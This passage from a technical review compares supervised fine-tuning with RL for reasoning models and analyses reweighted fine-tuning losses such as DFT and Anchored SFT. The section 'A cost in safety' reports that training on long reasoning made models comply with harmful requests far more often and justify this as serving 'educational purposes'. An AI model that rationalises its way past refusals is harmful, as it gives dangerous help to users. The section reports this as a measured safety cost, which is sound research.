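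These experiments show that SFT can transfer, but they don't show that it transfers as well as RL. To compare the two, Ren and colleagues ran GRPO from the same base model with the same problems, batch size and number of updates. SFT scored higher on all five reasoning tests, including 63.3% against 51.2% in science and 66.0% against 19.7% on AIME 2024. The results on general abilities were mixed.

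This RL run was weak. Huan and colleagues' RL model started from the same base and reached 55.7% on AIME 2024 after 140 steps of training on a different set of problems. SFT also used solutions from a stronger model, while GRPO used only a checker. Ren and colleagues did not match compute between the two methods, and they don't claim a general advantage for SFT.

### A cost in safety

Training on the long reasoning that helped most on these tests also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues measured this with HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful instructions. GPT-4.1 graded each reply from 1, a refusal, to 5, full compliance, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. For Qwen3-14B-Base, the success rate was 20.0% before training, 23.3% after SFT on data with the reasoning deleted, and 53.7% after SFT on data that included it. SFT with long reasoning also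 raised the rate substantially in the other two models they tested.

The problems and final solutions were the same in both training sets, so the reasoning text must have caused the difference. It is less clear which feature of that text was responsible. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned to persist through obstacles and treated its own tendency to refuse as another obstacle. In their examples, the base model refuses briefly, while the trained model begins with warnings, justifies the answer as serving "educational purposes", and then gives the harmful details.

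They also counted such rationalisations automatically, and found them in 6.3% of replies from the base model, 31.0% after training without the reasoning and 67.3% after training with it. Across checkpoints of the long-reasoning run, this share had a correlation of 0.98 with the attack success rate. Some of that correlation may reflect length, because the detector flags a reply when its thinking contains more than two telltale phrases, which is more likely in a long text.

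Ren and colleagues report no safety scores for their GRPO models, so the result doesn't show that RL would have been safer. It is still a reason for caution about training on long reasoning.

### Varied prompts and written reasoning

Lin used the same card game, with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. During training, the Sokoban models answered with "up", "down", "left" or "right". The tests replaced these words with numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols, or made the puzzle harder.

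SFT on bare answers under one fixed prompt reproduced the original failure. Qwen solved 98% of the training puzzles but none of the puzzles with renamed moves. To find out why, Lin built a fake version of the test, in which the prompt specified numbers but the scoring program accepted only the original words. Qwen scored 93% on it and Llama 90%. Both models could still solve the puzzles, but ignored the part of the prompt that had never changed during training. Chu and colleagues' navigation model lost most of its score for the same reason.

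The remedy was to vary that part of the prompt. For each training example, Lin drew four random words and told the model which direction each one meant. In the card game, the training prompts gave the jack, queen and king various values up to 10. Separately, Lin tested demonstrations that included written-out reasoning. For Qwen, the success rates in per cent were:

| Training | Cards, trained rule | Cards, faces count 7 | Cards, faces count 11, 12, 13 | Cards, five per hand | Sokoban, arbitrary symbols | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes |
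|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, bare answers | 61 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| SFT, varied prompts | 78 | 70 | 7 | 1 | 84 | 9 |
| SFT, written reasoning | 95 | 90 | 86 | 26 | 22 | 28 |
| SFT, both | 96 | 93 | 89 | 29 | 100 | 40 |
| RL | 93 | 87 | 80 | 22 | 55 | 10 |

Lin's conclusion that varied prompts solve the problem Chu and colleagues reported holds for renamed moves. But in the rule change that Chu and colleagues used, with face cards worth 11, 12 and 13, varied prompts alone raised success only from 6% to 7%, while written reasoning raised it to 86%. So for Qwen, the unfamiliar arithmetic was a larger obstacle than the unfamiliar rule. Writing out its reasoning lets a model try several combinations before giving a formula, instead of having to find the right one without intermediate steps.

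Several details of the comparison favour SFT. The written reasoning came from Qwen3-8B after Lin had trained it with RL on each task, so the SFT models were imitating a model trained with RL. For every method, Lin chose the checkpoint with the best average over the tests in the table and a few others, so the results don't show any later collapse. The RL reward in Sokoban was also poor, because it gave full marks only for the move a search algorithm had chosen, even if another move was just as good. With Llama, RL solved only 43% of the training puzzles, so it is a weak baseline for harder ones. On five-card hands, where Llama's RL run had gone well, RL beat the best SFT model by 37% to 23%.

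### Equal numbers of rollouts

SFT usually trains a model on one solution per problem, while GRPO with eight rollouts scores eight. To remove this difference, Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 17,400 mathematics problems for roughly one epoch, then built SFT datasets of several sizes for the same problems. One had a single correct answer per problem, and another had as many correct answers as GRPO had sampled (39,623). The largest added 98,641 wrong answers, for a total of about 138,000, one for each rollout GRPO had used.

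The answers came from Qwen3-14B, from the model that Hou and colleagues had just trained with RL, or from a mixture of the two. On twelve tests of reasoning outside mathematics, the base model averaged 33.8 and the RL model 43.8. The SFT models averaged:

| Source of the SFT answers | One answer per problem | As many answers as RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
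| 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT can generalise better than RL, but their results suggest that the two generalise about equally well. Their best SFT mixture leads RL by 0.6 points, which is about one standard error if the two measurements are independent. Choosing the best of several mixtures also favours SFT, and the standard errors leave out variation between training runs because they trained each model only once. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

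The source of the answers matters more than the budget. When Qwen3-14B was the only source, giving SFT the same full budget as RL raised its average by less than two points and left it seven points behind RL. SFT matched RL only when it imitated a model already trained with RL. This is evidence that the SFT loss can pass on a skill that generalises, but a developer would still have to run RL first.

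More than 70% of the answers in the largest dataset had a wrong result, and adding them helped. Hou and colleagues asked two language models to check 10,000 of the wrong answers from each dataset. One rated the intermediate reasoning correct or mostly correct in 91% of cases, and the other in 82%. Replacing about 10,000 wrong answers with new correct ones left the average almost unchanged, at 43.4, but that was only a tenth of the wrong answers. Yu and colleagues report that Tian and colleagues also improved out-of-distribution results by training on incorrect reasoning.

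Hou and colleagues also tested whether the larger datasets helped only because they took more compute. They trained on fewer different answers for more passes, using roughly the same total compute, and the general reasoning scores fell. This seems to contradict Ren and colleagues, who found repetition better than variety, but the experiments' very different budgets may explain the conflict. Ren and colleagues compared runs of about 20,500 examples, perhaps too few for a model to learn long reasoning in one pass. At 138,000 examples, a model may already have learned the basic pattern and gain more from new answers than from repetition. No one has tested this explanation directly.

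### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues think that larger datasets help because they contain rarer ways of solving problems. They had a language model label the methods in each training answer, and it identified 138 methods, from modular arithmetic to proof by contradiction. The RL-trained model's data covered 101 methods with one answer per problem and 132 with eight.

This increase is less informative than it looks, because a method counted as covered if it appeared at least 100 times, and more methods will reach that threshold in a dataset eight times larger even if their proportions stay the same. In a more informative experiment, Hou and colleagues removed answers that used rare methods from the training data. The resulting model used such methods less often in tests (455 times instead of 550 on MMLU-Pro), which shows that the training data affect which methods a model uses. Hou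 and colleagues don't report how much removing these answers changed the model's overall score.

They also prove a theorem about a much simpler model, with one attention layer and one training update. Each question has $K$ correct methods, and $p_k$ is the share of SFT demonstrations that use method $k$. One method is common, and each of the others has a share that shrinks towards zero as $K$ grows. In the test, only one method works for each problem. For a test problem that needs method $k$, the results are:

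$$\text{RL error}=O(K^{-3})\quad\text{for every }k$$

$$\text{SFT error}=O(K^{-3})\ \text{ if }\ p_k\ge\frac{1}{\log K},\qquad \text{SFT success}\le\frac12\ \text{ if }\ p_k\le\frac1K$$

With 100 methods, SFT would reliably learn a method that appears in at least about 22% of the demonstrations, and would fail at least half the time on one that appears in less than about 1%. These numbers are only illustrative, because the theorem concerns large $K$. RL learns all 100 methods because every correct method earns the same reward.

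The theorem explains how unbalanced data can harm SFT, but not why more data from the same source should help. The thresholds apply to shares, and sampling eight times as many answers from one model leaves the expected shares unchanged. SFT also can't reach the safe threshold for every method, because at most four methods can each have a 22% share. The result for RL depends on the generous assumption that the simple model starts with no preference among the methods, so the first update strengthens them all equally. A pretrained language model already prefers some methods, and RL may strengthen those preferences.

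### Answer format

In Hou and colleagues' experiments with one answer per problem, the SFT model that imitated Qwen3-14B scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro. Guessing among the test's ten options would give about 10%, so most of the model's answers must have ended too early or been in a form that the scoring program could not read. Hou and colleagues name the evaluation program and say they used its default chat template, but don't describe how it extracts an answer.

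The same model scored 0.8% on MMLU-Pro+, a variant of the test. Leaving out both tests and averaging the other ten changes the comparison considerably:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | Average of all 12 tests | Average without MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.2 | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| RL | 45.7 | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT, 70% RL-trained model, 30% Qwen3-14B | 21.3 | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| SFT, RL-trained model | 19.4 | 38.7 | 43.2 |
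| SFT, Qwen3-14B | 1.1 | 34.9 | 41.7 |

On the remaining ten tests, before budgets are matched, RL's lead over the Qwen3-14B imitator shrinks from about nine points to three, and its lead over the best mixture almost disappears. Some of the improvement that Hou and colleagues attribute to larger datasets may therefore come from learning to give readable answers. The problem also affects their evidence on rare methods, because they counted the use of those methods on the two excluded tests.

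RL's gain probably includes a similar effect. The base model scored slightly below chance on MMLU-Pro, so part of the rise to 45.7% after RL may come from answers in a more readable format. Without the two tests, RL's average gain over the base model falls from ten points to seven.

Ren and colleagues' results strengthen the suspicion that answer format also explains why Huan and colleagues' SFT model scored only 2.3% on HaluEval. Ren and colleagues used the same base model and teacher, and their model scored 76.0% after one pass of SFT, up from 54.7%. At that point it had trained for less time than Huan and colleagues' model, so longer training can't explain its higher score. The two groups must have differed in training details, how they ran the test, or both.

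### The remaining gap

When SFT uses verified solutions with long reasoning, varied prompts, enough passes over the data and a capable base model, RL has no clear lead in transfer to other reasoning subjects or in handling changed rules in these two puzzles. No single study has met all these conditions and also compared SFT with a well-tuned RL run. Hou and colleagues matched budgets most carefully, but they trained for one pass at the low learning rate that Ren and colleagues found insufficient, so the seven-point deficit of Hou and colleagues' Qwen3-14B imitator could come from short training, unreadable answers or unsuitable data.

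RL's strongest remaining advantage is that it doesn't need demonstrations of this quality. In both studies where SFT matched a comparable RL run, an RL-trained model had written most or all of the reasoning used for SFT. RL produced that reasoning with only a checker and a starting model that sometimes succeeded. This advantage matters less when a stronger model's solutions are already available, as Qwen3-32B's were for Ren and colleagues.

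It is less clear how well models retain their existing abilities and behaviour. Ren and colleagues chose to start from base models, which had less instruction-following ability to lose, but Granite still lost 13 points on IFEval, and Qwen3-14B-Base complied with harmful requests more than twice as often. Their results don't show that a finished assistant would keep its abilities, or its refusals, through the same training.

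## The SFT gradient read as a policy gradient, and the reweighted losses built on it

Better data and longer training improve SFT without changing its loss. Other researchers argue that the loss itself makes SFT generalise poorly. They support this by rewriting the SFT gradient so that it resembles the gradient used in RL. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used this rewriting to explain the poor generalisation and design a replacement loss.

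### From imitation to a reward

Let $g(y)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the direction in which the weights must move to make answer $y$ to prompt $x$ more likely. For a prompt with one demonstration $y^*$, SFT moves the weights in the direction $g(y^*)$. The derivation first writes this as a sum over every answer the model could give. The indicator $\mathbf 1[y=y^*]$ is 1 for the demonstration and 0 for anything else, so only one term survives:

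$$g(y^*)=\sum_y \mathbf 1[y=y^*]\,g(y)$$

Multiplying and dividing each term by the answer's probability changes nothing:

$$=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\mathbf 1[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,g(y)$$

A sum that weights each answer by its probability is an average over answers sampled from the model:

$$=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\cdot\mathbf 1[y=y^*]\cdot g(y)\right]$$

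This technique, importance sampling, reweights samples from one distribution to give an average over another. The policy gradient in RL is the average of $r(x,y)\,g(y)$ over the same samples. SFT therefore looks like RL with a reward of 1 for an exact copy of the demonstration, 0 for everything else, and an extra weight of 1/probability. *GFT* (2026), which introduces Group Fine-Tuning, starts from the same derivation.

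Wu and colleagues base their argument on the last line. The implicit reward is sparse because it is nonzero only when the output exactly matches the demonstration. The weight grows without limit as the demonstration becomes less likely under the model, which they say makes gradients excessively large and training unstable. They conclude that SFT overfits to rare exact matches and generalises worse than RL.

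### Testing the argument

The SFT gradient can correctly be rewritten as a policy gradient, but the two are the same vector, so the rewriting can't make the gradient larger or less stable. The 1/probability weight always cancels the chance of sampling the demonstration. If the model would write the demonstration once in a thousand attempts, then on average 999 of a thousand samples contribute nothing and one contributes with a weight of 1,000, so the average weight is 1. If the chance falls to one in a million, the weight rises to a million and the average is still 1.

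SFT takes the demonstration from the dataset and computes the only nonzero term directly, so the inverse-probability weight doesn't make its gradient estimates vary wildly. The weight would have that effect in an algorithm that sampled answers and waited for an exact match. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless repeats the claim that the implicit reward causes unbounded variance. If each token of a 300-token solution had a probability of 0.8, the whole solution would have a probability of about $10^{-29}$. If the corresponding weight of $10^{29}$ really scaled the update, it would ruin the model at the first step.

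For the same reason, the sparsity of SFT's implicit reward matters less than it seems. Sparse rewards slow RL down because most samples get no reward, whereas SFT gets a gradient from every demonstration. SFT still gives no credit to correct answers that differ from the demonstration.

The form of this gradient is not enough to show that SFT causes overfitting. Pretraining minimises the same loss, so it has the same implicit reward and the same weight, yet it produces the general abilities that SFT is said to damage. Ren and colleagues also used this loss in the long SFT runs whose gains transferred from mathematics to science and programming.

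The RL reading doesn't determine the remedy either. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts from a similar reading but identifies a different defect, the lack of a baseline like the group mean in GRPO. It sets the baseline to the model's current success probability, so a question that the model answers correctly 90% of the time gets a weight of 0.1, and one it answers correctly 10% of the time gets 0.9. Wu and colleagues' remedy instead gives more weight to what already has high probability under the model.

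### How SFT divides its effort

The argument does point to a real property of SFT, which is how it divides its effort between likely and unlikely tokens. Before choosing a token, a model computes a score, or logit, $z_a$ for every possible next token $a$, and converts these scores to probabilities:

$$p_a=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

If the demonstration's next token is $y$, the loss for that token is $-\log p_y$, and its derivatives are

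$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_y}=p_y-1,\qquad \frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_a}=p_a\quad\text{for } a\neq y$$

SFT therefore pulls the target's logit up with a strength of $1-p_y$ and pushes every other logit down in proportion to its probability. The pull never exceeds 1, even when the target is very unlikely. The gradient with respect to the model's weights also depends on how strongly each weight affects the logits. That factor can be large, but it isn't divided by the target's probability. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) observes that the logit gradients shrink as the target becomes likely.

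SFT concentrates on the tokens that the model predicts worst. In *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) explain why this both helps and harms. An unlikely token may contain something the model needs to learn, but it may also be an error or just one of several equally good wordings, and SFT gives it the same weight in each case.

### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu and colleagues' replacement, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability:

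$$L_{\text{DFT}}=-\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the demonstration's $t$-th token, and $\mathrm{sg}$, for stop-gradient, means that the training program treats the factor as a constant. Because $p\,\nabla\log p=\nabla p$, DFT maximises the token's probability, while SFT maximises its logarithm. The pull on the target's logit becomes $p(1-p)$:

| Probability of the target token | Pull under SFT | Pull under DFT |
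|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

DFT reduces the gradient on a target token's logit by only 10% when the model gives that token a probability of 0.9, but by a factor of 100 when the probability is 0.01. Suppose a ten-token sentence names a company's new director, and the name is a single token that carries the only new fact. The model gives the name a probability of 0.01 and each of the other nine tokens 0.9. The name then accounts for 52% of the total gradient on the target logits under SFT, but only 1.2% under DFT.

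The weight rises as the token becomes more likely, so DFT can still learn the name, but slowly. In a toy case with two possible tokens and small training steps applied directly to the logits, DFT takes about 19 times as many steps as SFT to raise the target's probability from 1% to 50%, and about 980 times as many if the probability starts at 0.01%. A real model shares its parameters between tokens, so these ratios are only illustrative.

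The derivation concerns whole answers, so each demonstration should be weighted by the probability of its whole answer. Wu and colleagues tested that version on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model. The model averaged 15.8% across five mathematics tests, compared with 15.9% before training and 31.6% with the token-by-token version. They explain that whole-answer probabilities are so small that the loss carries almost no information. The version that follows most directly from the theory did not improve the model's score, which suggests that DFT's gains come from how it treats individual tokens.

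### Where DFT gains and where it loses

Wu and colleagues trained five models for one pass on 100,000 problems from NuminaMath. The table gives average percentage scores on the five mathematics tests. It includes the results they obtained for comparison with importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT), which Qin and Springenberg introduced in 2025.

| Model | Before training | SFT | iw-SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
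| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 14.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 30.3 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 39.6 | 37.2 |

DFT beat SFT on every model. It also led at all four learning rates that Wu and colleagues tried on the 1.5B model, so a poor choice of rate for SFT doesn't explain the gap. But the choice of data favours DFT. The models were trained on NuminaMath, which lowered even the mathematics score in Ren and colleagues' comparison, so SFT had unusually weak data to imitate. When the training data was instead verified reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, three passes of SFT raised the 1.5B model to 29.2% and three passes of DFT raised it to 38.2%. DFT's lead fell from nearly 14 points to 9.

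Wu and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1, which may also favour DFT. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At 0 it always picks the most likely token, and at 1 it samples from its own probabilities, so a long solution can fail because of one poorly chosen token. A loss that concentrates probability on the most likely tokens reduces such errors, even if the model has learned no new mathematics.

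Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They had the 1.5B model write four answers to each of 100,000 problems and kept about 140,000 correct ones. Training on these answers raised the model's average to 24.0% with the ordinary SFT loss and 35.4% with DFT. The training text came entirely from the model, so DFT must have made existing abilities more reliable. GRPO scored 32.0% in the same comparison, but it used only four rollouts per prompt and they reported only one configuration, so this is limited evidence that DFT can replace RL.

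DFT also helped with programming. After DFT on 10,000 general prompts with highly rated answers, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B averaged 62.3% on a test covering several programming languages, compared with 57.6% after SFT and 57.8% before training.

Wu and colleagues compared token probabilities on the training set after SFT and after DFT. SFT had raised them fairly evenly, but DFT had pushed more tokens to very high or very low probabilities. The least likely tokens were mostly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. Much of what DFT downweights is therefore wording, which matters little when the goal is a correct final number.

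Ignoring unlikely tokens does more harm when the training data contain facts. On Natural Questions, a set of real users' factual questions with answers from Wikipedia, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Wu and colleagues conclude that DFT reinforces a model's existing predictions, and they recommend ordinary SFT for learning facts.

### Anchors, importance weights and clipping

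Zhu, Su and colleagues found a similar weakness with medical questions, and attribute it to drift. Under DFT, a demonstration that becomes more likely also gains weight, so training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data and the model moves far from where it started. Their method, Anchored SFT, adds a penalty for that movement:

$$L_{\text{ASFT}}=L_{\text{DFT}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{base}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

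The anchor requires a second, frozen copy of the model during training.

They trained Llama-2-7B on medical multiple-choice questions for three passes with $\lambda=0.05$. The average on three medical tests was 31.4% before training, and afterwards:

| Training questions | SFT | SFT with KL penalty | DFT | Anchored SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33.4 | 31.0 | 29.2 | 42.0 |
| 30,000 | 36.0 | 31.3 | 33.1 | 42.0 |
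| 100,000 | 35.7 | 31.9 | 38.1 | 40.0 |

DFT did worse than SFT on the two smaller datasets but better on the largest, so the harm to factual learning varies with dataset size. Anchored SFT adds a KL penalty to DFT. With 10,000 questions, the penalty alone and DFT alone each left the model below its starting score, but surprisingly, together they raised it by almost 11 points. Preventing drift would explain why adding the penalty stops DFT from lowering the score, but not why the combination beats SFT by nearly 9 points. In mathematics, where DFT already worked well, adding the penalty raised the score by 1.0 point with 10,000 problems, lowered it by 0.5 with 30,000 and raised it by 4.5 with 100,000. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes using Anchored SFT to fine-tune a 744-billion-parameter model.

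Importance-weighted SFT starts from a different link between SFT and RL, which Zhu, Su and colleagues also set out. Suppose a distribution $\pi_{\text{data}}$ produced the answers, and a reward $r$ of 1 or 0 marks which ones are good. Let $u=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)$. Since $u\ge 1+\log u$ for any positive $u$,

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r]=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{data}}}[u\,r]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{data}}}[r\,(1+\log u)]$$

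On the right-hand side, training can change only the average of $r\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is the SFT objective on the good answers. SFT on filtered data therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound is exact at $u=1$ and loosens as the model moves away from the data. At $u=4$, for example, the right-hand expression is only 2.4.

Jiang and colleagues describe iw-SFT as tightening this bound with importance weights, multiplying each demonstration's term by $q(y)/\pi_{\text{data}}(y)$, where $q$ is an auxiliary distribution. The bound is tighter when $q$ is closer to the current model than $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is. Wu and colleagues found that iw-SFT beat DFT on the strongest model and lost on the other four. However, they cut iw-SFT's training to one pass and otherwise used its published settings, so it may not have reached its best performance.

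Proximal SFT limits the speed of change instead. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) treat SFT as a policy gradient on demonstrations with a constant advantage of 1, and borrow the clipping used in PPO. For each demonstration token, the method maximises

$$\min\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},\;1+\epsilon\right)$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is a recent copy of the model that the program refreshes during training. With $\epsilon=0.28$, a token stops contributing once its probability is 28% above the old copy's value. A token that starts at 0.01 keeps its full SFT pull until it reaches 0.0128, then waits for the next refresh. It would need about 16 refreshes to reach 0.5 if it stopped exactly at the limit each time. A token at 0.9 can never hit the limit, because its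 probability can't rise by 28%. Proximal SFT therefore slows the learning of unlikely tokens but, unlike DFT, doesn't give them a smaller weight from the start.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues trained two instruction-following models on long mathematical reasoning. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Model and method | Mathematics | Seven other tests | IFEval alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before training | 38.0 | 59.9 | 73.9 |
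| SFT | 48.0 | 57.9 | 54.4 |
| Proximal SFT | 47.0 | 61.3 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before training | 20.1 | 52.7 | 78.1 |
| SFT | 36.8 | 50.5 | 33.5 |
| Proximal SFT | 35.9 | 59.3 | 69.8 |

Proximal SFT scored about one point lower than ordinary SFT in mathematics but kept most of the models' ability to follow instructions. Much of its lead on the other tests comes from IFEval, which measures that ability. Without IFEval, the lead falls from 3.4 points to 0.8 for Qwen and from 8.8 to 4.2 for Llama. Running ordinary SFT first raised the mathematics scores above those of SFT alone, but IFEval then fell to 55.1% for Qwen and 33.1% for Llama, because the clipping can't restore abilities that ordinary SFT has already removed.

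### The best loss depends on the task

DFT's mixed results raise the question of when muting unlikely tokens is a good idea. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared a family of losses that includes both SFT and DFT:

$$f_\alpha(p)=\frac{1-p^\alpha}{\alpha},\qquad \text{pull on the target logit}=p^\alpha(1-p)$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the loss becomes $-\log p$, the SFT loss. At $\alpha=1$ it is $1-p$, which has the same gradient as DFT. The gradient with respect to the target token's logit is largest at $p=\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, so $\alpha=1$ favours tokens with probability near 0.5 and $\alpha=10$ favours those near 0.91.

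They hypothesised that the best loss depends on how much the base model already knows about the task. They measured this by the average probability that the model gave to the training tokens before fine-tuning. It was about 0.8 for mathematics, between 0.5 and 0.6 for medical reasoning, and between 0.01 and 0.07 for puzzles that ask the model to read text drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters. They also trained models on instructions in seven languages with little training text, including Wolof, Yoruba and Nepali.

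The table shows results for some of their models, all after one pass. Puzzle scores measure exact matches, and the other scores are averages over several tests or languages.

| Task | Model | Before training | SFT loss | DFT-type loss ($\alpha=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine | Llama-3.1-8B | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
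| Medicine | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.6 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Seven languages | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 | 16.1 | 11.5 |
| Seven languages | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7 | 16.2 | 13.3 |
| Puzzles | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

The DFT-type loss did better than the SFT loss in mathematics but worse on the puzzles, as the hypothesis predicts. On the puzzles, the DFT-type loss barely trains the model on the right answers, because the model initially gives nearly every target token a probability close to zero. Even with the SFT loss, only Qwen2.5-7B solved a useful share of the puzzles. Varying $\alpha$ gave the same pattern. In mathematics, accuracy rose until $\alpha$ reached about 1 and then stayed level. On the puzzles, the lowest value tested, 0.1, worked best, and performance fell quickly as $\alpha$ approached 1.

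Li, Qiu and colleagues also trained on mathematics with the SFT loss but skipped every token with a probability below 0.2. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then scored 38.2%, slightly above its score with the DFT-type loss, and the other three models came within a point of theirs. When they divided the tokens by probability, the least likely tenth caused most of the damage. The exact formula therefore seems to matter less than removing the unlikely tokens.

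Model size appeared to have a similar effect. Li, Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on general instructions and had an automatic judge compare the answers, with a correction for length. The DFT-type loss won 41.0% of comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 49.6% at 7 billion and 57.5% at 14 billion. They say that only model size changed in this test, but they list a learning rate fifty times higher for the smallest model than for the largest. A high rate could change which loss works better, so the trend may not be due to size.

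The comparison between subjects has a similar problem, because mathematics answers were sampled at temperature 1 and medical and puzzle answers at temperature 0. Part of the DFT-type loss's advantage in mathematics may therefore come from fewer random mistakes during sampling. Such mistakes can't explain the puzzle results, where the SFT loss did better because models trained with it learned something that models trained with the DFT-type loss did not.

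Average token probability is also a doubtful measure of knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B gave the mathematics solutions an average probability of about 0.8 but scored only 0.9% on the tests. Solutions contain many predictable words and repeated expressions, which a model can predict without being able to solve the problem.

### New facts and errors can look alike

A smaller experiment by Li, Qiu and colleagues suggests that knowledge isn't the only deciding factor. They trained two models that already answered more than 80% of OpenBookQA's science and common-sense questions correctly. In one version the training labels were clean, and in the other the researchers changed some labels. The scores, in per cent, were:

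| Model | Clean labels, SFT loss | Clean labels, DFT-type loss | Noisy labels, SFT loss | Noisy labels, DFT-type loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.0 | 86.2 | 27.2 | 85.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.0 | 93.4 | 27.0 | 91.6 |

Li, Qiu and colleagues classify the clean version as a task where the model is weak and the noisy version as one where it is strong. But the models and questions are the same in both versions, so the model's knowledge can't have changed. The difference is that an unlikely label usually corrects a mistake in the clean version but often introduces one in the noisy version. The size of the collapse is puzzling, because they describe the noise only as small, and 27% is close to guessing among four options.

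Their theorem compares how quickly two losses improve the model at the first instant of training, and shows that the order reverses between a weak and a strong model. It assumes that the weak model gives every token equal probability, and that the strong model usually gives high combined probability to the correct token and the demonstration's token. The full statement also requires a suitable rate of wrong labels. This dependence on noise makes the result compatible with the OpenBookQA experiment, but the theorem doesn't show that knowledge alone determines the best loss.

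A developer who wants to teach facts and reasoning from the same dataset therefore faces a conflict. Muting unlikely tokens protects the model from errors and arbitrary wording, but it also suppresses new names, dates and terms. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, propose a compromise that gives a token with probability $p$ the weight

$$w(p)=p\,\max\left(0,\;\log\frac{0.93}{0.07}-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

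This weight is largest at medium probabilities. Multiplied by $1-p$, it gives a pull of 0.071 on a token with probability 0.01 and 0.035 on one with probability 0.9. The unlikely token gets twice the pull of the likely one, whereas it gets ten times as much under SFT and a ninth as much under DFT. Sabbaghi and colleagues report better mathematics results than both SFT and DFT on three models. But at a probability of 0.0001 the pull is only 0.0012, so a very unfamiliar name still has little influence.

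Other methods use entropy to decide which unlikely tokens to keep. Suppose the target has probability 0.01. If the model spreads its probability evenly over a hundred tokens, its entropy is 4.6 nats, and the target may well be a fact the model hasn't learned. If it gives 0.98 to one other token, its entropy is only about 0.1 nats, and the demonstration contradicts a confident prediction. Li, He and colleagues call this second case a confident conflict. EAFT, which Diao and colleagues introduced in 2026, gives such targets less weight.

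EAFT's entropy-based weight protects the model's correct knowledge, but it also protects confident mistakes. If a model assigns probability 0.98 to Sydney and 0.01 to Canberra as Australia's capital, the weight shrinks the gradient that would correct it. Yu and colleagues describe RankTuner, which does the reverse and gives more weight to unlikely targets when entropy is low. Neither probability nor entropy shows whether the demonstration is correct. Checking that requires outside information, such as a second source for the fact or a program that tests the solution.

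## Training on the model's own outputs and staying close to the base model

DFT and the other reweighted losses change how much each token of a demonstration counts, but the demonstration still comes from a source other than the model. In RL, the model learns from answers it has just generated. According to a rival explanation of RL's results, this training makes some of the model's existing answers more likely and others less likely, so it changes the model less than imitation does and preserves more of its abilities.

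### The nearest correct policy

Suppose a base model answers a question with A, which is wrong, with probability 0.6. It gives B and C, which are both right, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. Training can reach a perfect score in many ways, because any split between B and C will do. One way is to drop A and keep B and C in their old proportion of three to one, so that B gets 0.75 and C gets 0.25. The divergence of this policy from the base model is

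$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{base})=0.75\log\frac{0.75}{0.3}+0.25\log\frac{0.25}{0.1}=\log\frac{1}{0.4}\approx 0.92\text{ nats}$$

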